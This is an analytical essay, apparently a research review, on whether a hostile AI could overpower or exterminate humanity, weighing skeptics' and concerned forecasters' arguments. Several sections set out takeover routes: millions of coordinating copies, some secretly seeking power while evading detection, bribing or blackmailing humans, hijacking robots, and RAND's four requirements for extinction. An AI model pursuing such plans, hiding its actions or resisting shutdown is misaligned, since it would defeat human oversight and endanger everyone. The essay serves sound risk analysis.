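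The models first divided each transcript by topic and summarised what the guest said about AI. They then turned the summaries into chains of reasoning, each leading from premises to a conclusion. Where a step was missing, they added a premise that the guest seemed to need. Finally, they compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one to find the "root divergence", the earliest point where the premises conflict.

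The 2025 version of the study had 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, which makes 1,118 pairs. The models classified 1,072 of these pairs as real disagreements. The table compares the root divergences with what we would expect if they depended only on how common each kind of premise was.

| Kind of premise | Share of root divergences | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
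| Causal (what leads to what) | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 27% | 15% |
| Factual (what is already the case) | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional (what a word means) | 17% | 4% |
| Moral (what is good or bad) | 1% | 15% |

(Shares do not add to exactly 100%.)

The guests' disagreements were rarely rooted in values. Truong and colleagues grouped the causal disagreements into 12 themes and found the same contrast in all of them. On the "design" view, AI is something people make, and engineers can choose how it behaves. On the "emergence" view, AI's behaviour comes from a process nobody fully understands, so it may do things its makers did not anticipate and cannot control.

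The models traced the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, to whether engineers can control AI's behaviour through design. In the chain the models extracted for LeCun, he argued that AGI would arrive gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people would keep improving the guardrails, as engineers did with jet engines. Yampolskiy argued that controlling superintelligence is impossible, and that it could come up with dangers people could neither imagine nor defend against.

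Nothing in that chain implies that a hostile superintelligence would lose. LeCun thinks people won't build one, though he also argued on the podcast that good AI systems would keep rogue ones in check, which is a claim about who would win. Someone with the design view can think, like Ben, that we would probably lose to a hostile AI but will never have to face one. A few of the 12 themes come closer to the last link, such as whether superior intelligence inevitably leads to a loss of human control, and whether people could manage a catastrophe once it had begun.

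The 2025 version also traced the disagreement to the bounds of human rationality, meaning the limits on how well people can foresee problems, control what they build and act together. On this account, optimists have more confidence in human foresight and institutions. That confidence could affect whether people expect humans to win, but it could also affect every other link, so it does not help much in telling Anna from Ben. Truong and colleagues revised the study in September 2026, with 209 conclusions about existential risk. They kept the contrast between design and emergence but left the bounds of rationality out of the abstract.

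The revision also catalogues the guests' arguments. In one entry, five guests argue that threats such as nuclear war and climate change should come first, because AI takeover is speculative, distant or physically constrained by comparison. Only the last reason is a doubt about whether AI would win, and the catalogue doesn't separate it from the other two. In another, three guests argue that a failure would be irreversible, partly because humans could not resist an AI that was already vastly more powerful.

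### How reliable is the extraction?

Two people checked samples of the chains and had reservations about 11 of 109 in 2025 and 4 of 200 in 2026. That is reassuring, but they compared the chains with the models' summaries, so they would have missed any remark by a guest about armies or robots that a summary left out. All three models agreed at least 75% of the time on every task, but this is weaker evidence because different models can make the same mistake.

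The finding about causal premises is less reliable than it appears from these numbers. About 96% of the chains in the 2025 version contain at least one premise that the guest never stated, and about half of the causal premises were unstated. Truong and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, by two of them and another researcher, in which language models attributed disagreements to causal beliefs too often. The same bias here would make causal disagreements look more common than they are. The categories are also debatable. The models labelled the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, but whether design can control AI's behaviour could just as well be a causal question.

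The 1,072 pairs are also not independent. They come from at most 69 conclusions, and each optimistic conclusion appears in up to 43 pairs, so one unusual argument can change the percentages a lot. I trust the study as a guide to what these guests disagreed about, but I put little weight on the exact percentages.

### What people leave out

A fixed question helps in studying one particular doubt because people have to answer it. The superforecasters gave a probability for disempowerment whether or not they usually thought about it. In an interview, people can stop at their first objection. A researcher who thinks AI will never have goals of its own has little reason to say who would win if it did. The researcher may have no opinion about that, or a strong one that never comes up. Open interviews therefore probably make doubts that AI could overpower humanity look rarer than they are.

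The interviewer also influences which doubts come up. Gates's interviewees responded to arguments Gates had chosen. People asked whether AI would have the wrong goals will mostly talk about goals, while people asked what happens after a hostile AI has escaped are more likely to talk about power stations, armies and other AI systems. A fixed question can also steer people, as Dietterich complained, but everyone gets the same wording.

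Selection bias is a problem for both surveys and interviews. AI Impacts chose its five interviewees for their optimism, Fridman invites guests who will interest his audience, and nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not respond. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If people with that view were twice as likely as others to respond, only about 63% of those invited would hold it. Low estimators who think the subject is silly are especially likely to ignore such a survey, so we know least about their reasons.

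## Does greater intelligence bring enough power to defeat humanity?

One of the three doubts about whether AI could win is that intelligence alone would not be enough to overpower humanity. The most careful proponents of this view accept that AI may become much better than us at many kinds of thinking, but they doubt that this would give it much power or that it would pull ahead quickly. Their arguments are fairly convincing for a single brilliant AI, but much less so for hundreds of millions of competent copies.

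### Planning in a chaotic world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. These are short-term tasks by their definition, because people can judge the product on its own merits. They expect AI to have little advantage in long-term tasks such as setting a ten-year strategy for a company or a country, where nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until someone has carried it out.

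Barak and Edelman's reason is that the world gets harder to predict the further ahead we look. A sophisticated weather model is far better than a simple one over a few days, but far enough ahead it does no better than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year. Beyond that point, extra intelligence doesn't improve the forecast. They think societies are similar, because societies contain huge numbers of people who are hard to predict and who react to each other.

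Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how severe this limit is in a simple case. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of 5 cm. Suppose the ball hits a disk a tiny distance d to one side of where we expected. The angle of the surface there differs by at least d/R, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, its position is off by at least

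L × 2d/R = 5d.

The error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. No amount of thinking can prevent this. Better instruments would help only a little, since a millionfold improvement in precision would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

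But people do get good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that an AI could likewise choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. A hostile AI would not need to know who will win an election in five years if it could collect money, computers and allies that would be useful whoever won.

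Chaos also affects both sides. If neither humans nor AI can see ten years ahead, the outcome will depend more on what they can do in a week or a month, the timescales on which Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest. They answer that humans will have AI too. They imagine an AI with long-term goals competing against humans assisted by AI systems that only do short-term tasks. Humans could use these systems to write provably secure software, for example, and so stop a hostile AI from hacking into anything important.

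This is probably their best argument, but it depends on short-term AI being about as useful as AI with long-term goals, so that nobody has to switch to long-term AI to stay competitive. It also depends on the short-term systems really acting in our interests. Barak and Edelman wrote in the era of GPT-3, when reinforcement learning (training by reward) had achieved little outside games. They argued that it would struggle with long tasks because any step might lead to a dead end. If each step has a 1% chance of a dead end, a system completes 100 steps 37% of the time but 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more successfully on open-ended work, which weakens this part of the argument.

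Barak and Edelman also offer some evidence from humans. In army entrance tests, Swedish men who became chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, and members of parliament scored 0.7 above. Doctors scored 1.2 above, although the chief executives earned three times as much. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

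In the same data, however, the executives' average rises with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.85 for the largest, which points the other way. Leaders also need connections, ambition and luck, while medical schools select directly for test scores. The data are decent evidence that a modest intellectual advantage over other people does not put someone in charge. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that differs from all of us by more than we differ from each other.

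### Foreseeing a loss without foreseeing the moves

People often ask how an AI would defeat us, and find the suggested answers far-fetched. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we can be confident of losing without knowing how. Someone playing against the best chess program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play just as well.

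The chess ratings show how confident this prediction can be. According to Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the highest human rating ever is 2882, and the best programs are above 3600. With a rating difference of D, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a difference of 718 this is about 0.016, or 1.6 points in a hundred games. (This assumes that the human and computer ratings are on the same scale, which is only roughly true.)

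Yudkowsky and Soares are right that being unable to name the winning move is poor evidence that there isn't one. But we know a chess program will beat a person because programs have done so thousands of times, in a game where both sides start with equal pieces and neither can change the rules. A conflict with AI would have no such track record or fixed rules, and humans would start with nearly all the armies, factories and legal authority. The chess analogy shows that a large enough advantage in intelligence can decide some contests, but not how large an advantage would make up for humanity's head start, or whether any would.

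### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think the word "intelligence" has confused the whole discussion. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans became powerful by making tools and organising themselves, and that AI is another tool that can make us more powerful. They expect people and organisations to stay mostly in control. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they also expect a growing share of human work to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

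In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in detail for separating intelligence from power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the discoveries of millions of other people and from institutions that let him trade with them. A genius living next door to Bob has much the same technology.

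So we should not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any human to invent weapons somewhat better than ours. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the greatest scientists of his time. An AI would need to do as much work as a whole society to match what that society can do.

An AI might also be unable to turn its work into power. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. An AI might not gain even that much, since its wages would probably go to its owner. It might also have no property, vote or legal standing, and people might reasonably refuse to trust it with anything important.

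These are good reasons to think that greater intelligence can fail to bring greater power, but some of them depend on what humans choose to do. If companies let AI systems manage their money and armies let them operate weapons, the systems will have power whether or not they have legal rights. A company that refuses may lose business to one that does not. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at learning from our accumulated knowledge and at coordinating with each other, so in these respects they might have a greater advantage than we would expect from their individual intelligence alone.

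She also says that the room for improvement above human level depends on the task. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful human, and there may be little more to gain from designing a better fork. In competitive tasks, though, one side can keep benefiting from being slightly better than the other, even when neither produces anything more of value. A fight for control is competitive, so an AI's plan could be far from perfect and still defeat us if ours were worse.

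### Humans and other species

The usual argument that intelligence brings power is that humans dominate other animals. Gorillas are stronger than us, but their survival depends on what we do. If AI becomes as superior to us as we are to them, our survival could depend on what it does.

Barak and Edelman think humans crossed a threshold that other animals did not, but that the important change was our ability to pass on knowledge. They estimate that the scientific revolution made the economy grow 10,000-fold, even though our brains are about the same as those of our hunter-gatherer ancestors. They compare this to universality in computing. Very simple machines can do only some calculations, but a machine that is general enough can do any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Beyond that point, resources matter more than the sophistication of each part. They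 think an AI takeover would require a second change as large as the first, and they see no strong reason to expect one.

Among other animals, greater intelligence does not reliably bring dominance. Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats or obviously control their environment more than gnats do. Carlsmith makes the same point by comparing chimpanzees and mice. The argument that intelligence brings dominance therefore rests on humans alone, who also have language, hands that can make tools, and large societies.

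Another important difference is that gorillas did not create us. They could not study early humans in a laboratory, train them, or refuse to give them tools, but we can do all of these things with AI.

These arguments still leave some reason for concern. If human power came from shared knowledge, AI may start with most of that knowledge, because it can read what we have written. An AI can also be copied in full, whereas each child takes decades to educate. The comparison with other species doesn't show that one very intelligent AI would dominate us, but a large society of AI systems that learn from each other would have the kind of advantage that humans had over gorillas.

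### Does research get harder faster than AI gets better?

AI might suddenly become powerful enough to defeat humanity if it could improve itself. In Nick Bostrom's best-known model of such an intelligence explosion, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that claims of such growth need extraordinary evidence, and that their defenders have not provided it. Fast growth often slows down. World population growth did so after a model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026.

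Thorstad's most concrete reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation), but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Chip makers doubled hardware capacity about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend far more on research to maintain that pace.

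A rough calculation shows what this implies for AI. Forty-three years of doubling every two years is 21.5 doublings. Each doubling must therefore have needed about 14% more research than the one before, since 1.14 multiplied by itself 21.5 times is roughly 18. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that each doubling of its capability multiplies its research output by g. The time needed for each doubling, compared with the last, is then

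1.14 / g.

If AI that is twice as capable does twice as much research (g = 2), each doubling of capability takes only 57% as long as the last, despite the diminishing returns. If it does only 10% more research (g = 1.1), each doubling takes longer than the last.

So diminishing returns do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Whether one happens depends partly on how steeply returns diminish and how much more research a better AI can do. AI research may be more like drug development than chip making, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. Thorstad makes a good case against assuming an explosion will happen, but the chip figures do not show that it won't.

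His argument is also about how fast AI would improve, not whether it would defeat humanity if it did. Someone who accepts it should expect people to have longer to notice problems and respond. That is a better reason to think AI won't defeat humanity soon than to think it never will. His argument has less force against one that doesn't assume superintelligence.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

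Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes such an argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI can do roughly what a remote worker can, and no better. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough to run an enormous number of copies.

His numbers come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared the computing power of AI with estimates for the human brain. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could then run the AI for

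10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds in total.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 300 million years of running time, or 300 million copies running for a year each. That many copies would equal roughly 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, but the copies would not need to sleep, so if they worked at human speed they would do as much work as 1.4 billion full-time employees.

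The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two assumptions. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, which is close to Cotra's central estimate, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky chose his numbers to represent AI arriving fairly early, around 2036, and says that using all of Cotra's central estimates would give more copies, because training would also need more computing power. The number of copies the company could run at once depends on its hardware. If training took a year, the same computers could run all 300 million at once, and if it took three months, they could run 1.2 billion.

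Having 300 million copies would not be enough by itself. China and India each have far more people than that, and neither can take over the world. But the copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, so Karnofsky expects their number to grow into the billions. He also assumes for the sake of argument that they all cooperate against us. People are most likely to reject this assumption, which bears on whether different AI systems would keep one another in check.

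Grace agrees that the total amount of AI labour matters, but stresses that we do not know how large it is. All the world's AI systems together probably could not take over if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. We also need to know how much of their work serves their own goals. If 1% of Karnofsky's 300 million copies secretly worked on gaining power, that would still be 3 million full-time conspirators, though they would have to avoid detection by the people and systems watching them.

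Humans could try to switch off the computers. Karnofsky thinks the copies could find human allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to be working normally while they used a company's own machines. This is the least certain part of his argument, because it depends more on security, buildings and supplies than on intelligence. Still, the calculation shows that "no single mind could outdo human civilisation" is not a sufficient reply. In this respect it supports Jenner and Treutlein (2022). *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* argues that Grace's objections either have answers already or disappear once we change the case for AI risk slightly.

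### Persuasion

So far, these arguments rely mostly on analogies and assumptions, but Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. They expected that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman were also skeptical about manipulation, and remarked that being smarter does not help much when taking a bone from a dog.

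*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

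| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(Changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something else. The leads come from slightly different comparisons, so they do not add up to one number for AI.)

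The debaters still lost after coaching that let them practise with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. This is good evidence that persuasion by text does not level off at the best human performance.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it only tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, even though many claims were inaccurate. The AI apparently won by making more points rather than better ones, which supports Karnofsky's emphasis on quantity more than the idea of an AI with irresistible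 arguments.

Most of the effect didn't last. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21p, and professional canvassers increased it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

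This is some evidence that intelligence helps in getting people to give something up. But giving a few pence to Save the Children is a much smaller concession than handing over a weapon or betraying an employer. The participants had agreed to chat with a stranger and were paid for it, and people may be harder to persuade in person or by someone they don't trust. An AI trying to take over might need to persuade only a few people in important positions, and we can't learn much about how easy that would be from average effects on thousands of volunteers.

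Human persuaders in the experiments also could not paste in text written by AI, so the experiments compared AI with unaided humans, whereas Barak and Edelman are concerned with humans who have AI of their own. A debater with a similar system could presumably write as much as the AI did. People trying to resist persuasion might also use AI to check claims, which the experiments did not test.

### Forecasting and long-term planning

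The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2023 study of skeptics, also runs ForecastBench, a test of how well AI predicts real events. The test uses Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model. It estimated that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026 if the trend continued.

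Even if AI has caught up with superforecasters, that would not show whether forecasting ability levels off near the human range. AI could stop at their score because the remaining uncertainty can't be reduced, as in pinball, or it could go well past them. The test questions are also about events the forecaster can't influence. An AI trying to gain power would cause some of the events itself, and would know more about its own plans than any human observer.

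Long-term planning is harder to test, almost by Barak and Edelman's definition. If researchers can score a plan after a few hours, it does not count as long-term, but if they have to wait ten years, the AI they tested will be obsolete. A simulation can avoid the wait. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The best model finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because the model misread a delivery schedule and never recovered.

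One person is a poor baseline, and models have improved a lot since then. A vending machine business also has no competitors trying to destroy it. The result is some evidence that AI can manage a business over many months of simulated time, but very weak evidence about whether it could carry out a secret plan against intelligent opponents.

### When the doubt holds

Doubts that intelligence brings enough power are most reasonable when the AI is a single system, or a small number of copies, with little access to money, weapons or computers. They are also reasonable if humans have reliable AI tools of similar ability, and if the AI would need detailed plans spanning many years to win. Slow progress would strengthen these doubts too, because people could learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrived.

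The doubt that greater intelligence would bring enough power is much weaker if AI systems do a large share of the world's intellectual work and enough of them want the same thing. They would then have the advantages of a society rather than of one clever individual, and would not need to be much smarter than us. The doubt would be weaker still if people had already put them in charge of important systems, or if the tools people relied on for defence were copies of the same AI. Chaos makes ten-year plans unreliable, but it would not protect us from an AI fast enough to finish many short tasks before we noticed the first.

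## Would physical and logistical obstacles stop a hostile AI?

Someone who accepts that AI could out-think humanity can still doubt that it could carry out its plans. Even hundreds of millions of AI copies would run on computers that people build and power, and could destroy.

This doubt combines two obstacles: acting in the physical world, which may take robots, factories, power, experiments or human helpers, and reaching every person on Earth. An AI that wanted control would have to overcome at least part of the first obstacle, but only an AI that wanted everyone dead would have to overcome both.

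### Acting without a body

Rosenberg and colleagues connect the 2023 skeptics' low expectations of robotics with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people do without thinking, such as walking or picking things up, are often the hardest to automate. Ash, the skeptic who compared AI to a cautious predator, doubted that most routes to extinction would work without huge advances in robotics, and wondered whether this doubt came from knowing too well how hard it is to keep machines running.

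Ash also pointed out that anything an AI invents, including weapons, takes time to deploy. An AI might design a weapon in an afternoon and then wait years for someone to build a factory to produce it. Two concerned participants thought the skeptics had a good point about how long it would take to bring AI into the economy.

Delay gives people time to fight back. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in which teams of forecasters summarised their arguments. One team expected humans to attack chip supplies, mining and robot manufacturing while a hostile AI tried to gain control of them. The team thought we should take into account the armed forces of every major power, since any of them might join in.

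A hostile AI would also depend on humans for a while, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If it killed the people who provide these before it had replacements for them, it would soon stop running.

The concerned group replied that people could do the physical work. One of them (alias Quentin) thought an AI could bribe or blackmail humans into acting for it, and could do much of what it needed through computers alone. Many powerful people already rely on others for physical work. The head of a mining company, for example, gives instructions and pays wages but seldom touches a drill. Workers hired over the internet would not need to know that their employer is an AI, or what their work is for.

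This reply is strong for anything that looks like ordinary business, such as renting computers or building a warehouse, but weaker for a project that would alarm the people working on it, because each extra helper might go to the police.

The skeptics' argument also relies on people noticing the danger in time, since armies can't defend against an enemy they don't know about. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the American research organisation RAND, finds no clear consensus on the best warning signs. Detection depends on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers, with little independent checking, and AI systems may behave differently in tests than in use.

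### If the economy grows first

Another reply is that the obstacles may be gone before any conflict starts. One concerned participant (alias Pascal) thought that if AI did cause an existential catastrophe, it would first raise economic growth to 15% a year. Growth would then pass 100% a year one to ten years later, and AI would become capable of the catastrophe one to ten years after that. On this path, companies and governments would build the robots and factories because doing so was profitable. The AI might win enough public support to reshape the world so that few people lived out of its reach, and it would know where those few were.

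Pascal's reply depends on very fast economic growth, which the skeptics did not expect, so part of the disagreement about physical obstacles is about economics. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The highest estimate from a skeptic was 11.2%, below the lowest estimate from a concerned participant, which was 15%.

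But only five of the eleven skeptics said fast economic growth would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe, while four said it would make no difference and two said it would lower their estimate. This suggests that expecting a slow physical economy is not the main reason most of them are calm. Some participants thought that growth on this scale would be evidence that people can control powerful AI.

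Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants about robots, specifically how they would react if an AI system could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions by 2030. Surprisingly, nine of the eleven skeptics said this would not change their estimates at all. One skeptic (alias Flint) thought this was 75% likely to happen, and put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1.1% whether it did or not. Four of the five concerned participants who answered said it would make them more worried.

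These answers suggest that robotics was a supporting reason for most skeptics rather than the main one. They do not show that the skeptics were insincere about it. A robot that builds a toy car is far less capable than a robot workforce that could run a mine, and someone who already expects the toy-building robot has no reason to be alarmed by it.

Skeptics ranked a question about progress in lethal technologies second by how much they expected the answer to change their estimates, while the median concerned participant expected no change. Only seven skeptics answered that question, and the order of most of the skeptics' questions was largely noise. Still, the contrast makes sense, because the concerned group already assumed that a superhuman AI would find a way to overpower humanity.

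### Robots and laboratories

By September 2025, robotics lagged behind other areas of AI but was improving. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) say that the market for humanoid robots was still at an early stage. Developers had begun to build large AI models that use text, images and other data to prepare robots for many tasks, but they had many problems to solve before the models would be practical. Vermeer and colleagues still thought someone might build a generally capable robot in the near future.

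Their main concern is that once such robots are common, a skilled attacker might take control of large numbers of them at once by exploiting a software flaw that many of them may share. The attacker could be a hostile government or a misaligned AI. Millions of robots are already in use, if we count drones, household machines and self-driving cars. A misaligned AI would then not have to build its own robots, because people would already have bought them and put them in their homes, factories and streets.

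Vermeer and colleagues also say that robots could weaken our ability to recover from an attack. If robots have taken over repairing power lines and pipelines, there may be too few people trained to do it.

Experiments are another possible bottleneck. An AI can read everything biologists have published, but it can't learn from an experiment until someone does it, and laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. In a related randomised laboratory trial, reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave novices help from AI models of mid-2025 and found no significant gain on the main outcome they had set out to measure.

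The trial is some evidence that knowledge alone does not make people competent in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence about a hostile AI, which could hire trained scientists instead of relying on novices. The models tested are also more than a year old, and the lack of a significant gain does not rule out a moderate one. The trial suggests that hands-on work slows things down, but not that it always will.

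Physical access is only one of the things AI currently lacks. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios lists five things AI would first have to get much better at: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut it down. The four besides access don't require a body, and an AI that had them could get access to real-world systems much more easily.

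### Reaching every last person

The 2022 tournament counted AI as causing extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. In a world of 8 billion people, AI would have to kill about 99.99994% of them to meet that definition. A disaster that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000 survivors, 160 times the threshold.

The forecasters named groups of people who would be hard to reach. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, which do not depend on the rest of civilisation. In the 2023 study, one skeptic (alias Ike) noted that roughly three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea live off the land in rural areas, so more than seven million people would remain even if nobody else survived. Others pointed out that humans are genetically diverse, so a single disease is unlikely to kill all of them, and that news travels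 fast enough for some people to isolate themselves.

They also thought an AI would have little reason to look for these people. One 2022 team compared isolated tribes to raccoons, which a hostile AI would presumably leave alone because they are no threat to it. A skeptic in 2023 (alias Kim) extended this reasoning, arguing that a more powerful AI would be more likely to succeed in exterminating us but would have less need to, and so would be less likely to try.

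Kim's argument assumes that an AI would kill everyone only to remove a threat. An AI might instead kill people as a side effect of using the land, energy and materials they depend on. Ike, though a skeptic, noted that humans have driven many species extinct without meaning to. A concerned participant (alias Riley) thought that an AI willing to kill most people would probably not care about the rest, who might die because of its construction projects.

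Side effects are a better explanation of why an AI might kill people than of how it could kill everyone. Humans have changed most of the planet's surface, yet animals still live in the places we have little use for. To kill the last people in the Sahara by accident, an AI would have to change the desert itself or the air above it, which would take a much larger industry than ours.

Flint, a skeptic, argued that human extinction would take "maximum persistent effort" from an AI that saw people as worse than worthless. Pascal asked whether it would matter if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said it would, and another skeptic (alias Claire) agreed that there was something to this. She said we mostly leave ants alone, but might not if we could get rid of them with such a small share of our resources.

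Pascal then compared two futures. In the first, AI makes the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, which multiplies output by

1.15³⁰ ≈ 66.

In the second it grows by 30% a year, which multiplies output by

1.30³⁰ ≈ 2,600.

Pascal thought 0.1% of the AI's resources would probably be too little in the first future, unless the AI also invented something radically new, but fairly likely to be enough in the second. If AI controlled the whole economy, 0.1% of it would be about 7% of the original world output in the first future and 260% in the second.

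The remote-survivors argument is strong against an AI with roughly the resources of a large country today, but weak against one that commands an economy thousands of times larger than ours. Skeptics who expect ordinary growth until 2100 can reasonably rely on it for this century, though they have much less reason to rely on it for the next thousand years.

Some concerned participants replied more simply that our failure to think of a method is poor evidence that none exists, because a superhuman AI could think of things we can't. This reply works against the claim that no weapon could kill everyone. It is less effective against the claim that any method would take long enough for people to hide, although a method nobody had imagined might be too fast for that.

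### RAND's search for a scenario

RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tests whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The study ignores any disaster that leaves survivors who could rebuild the population. Michael Vermeer, who led it and was also the first author of the robotics paper, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started as skeptics. They hypothesized that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong.

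They looked at three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** The team thought an engineered pandemic was a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they saw what was happening.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave some places where people could live. There are much stronger greenhouse gases that could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on a very large scale and evade international monitoring.

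The hypothesis therefore did well against nuclear war but not against the other two threats. Vermeer's conclusion is that extinction would be immensely hard for an AI to bring about, but not impossible. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team found that an AI would need four things:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
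3. It would have to persuade humans to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without humans to support it, because it would still have to finish off the survivors after society collapsed.

If an AI lacked any one of these, the attempt would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) says the study shows that AI is currently unlikely to wipe us out on its own. That may be right, but it makes the study sound like a forecast. Vermeer was skeptical about the value of putting probabilities on AI extinction, and the list of what a future AI would need doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build it.

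This kind of search can more easily show that a route to extinction exists than that none does, because there may be threats the team did not examine. Its finding about nuclear weapons is good evidence only about nuclear weapons. The findings about disease and climate are more informative about whether physical obstacles would stop a hostile AI, because the researchers started out expecting to find no route to extinction.

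*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, disputes the order of events, arguing that an AI could gain lasting control first and kill people later. The AI could then order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons. Past genocides show that governments can kill huge numbers of the people they rule even with simple technology. An AI with secure control would also have no need to hurry, because it could take billions of years.

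If the AI had secure control, this would answer most of the remote-survivors argument. People on a distant island can hide from an attack for a few years, but not from a permanent world government with a reason to look for them. Having so much time does not help an AI meet a deadline of 2100, though, or gain control in the first place. If the objection is right, whether an AI could kill everyone depends on whether it could take over.

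### How much of the gap does extinction explain?

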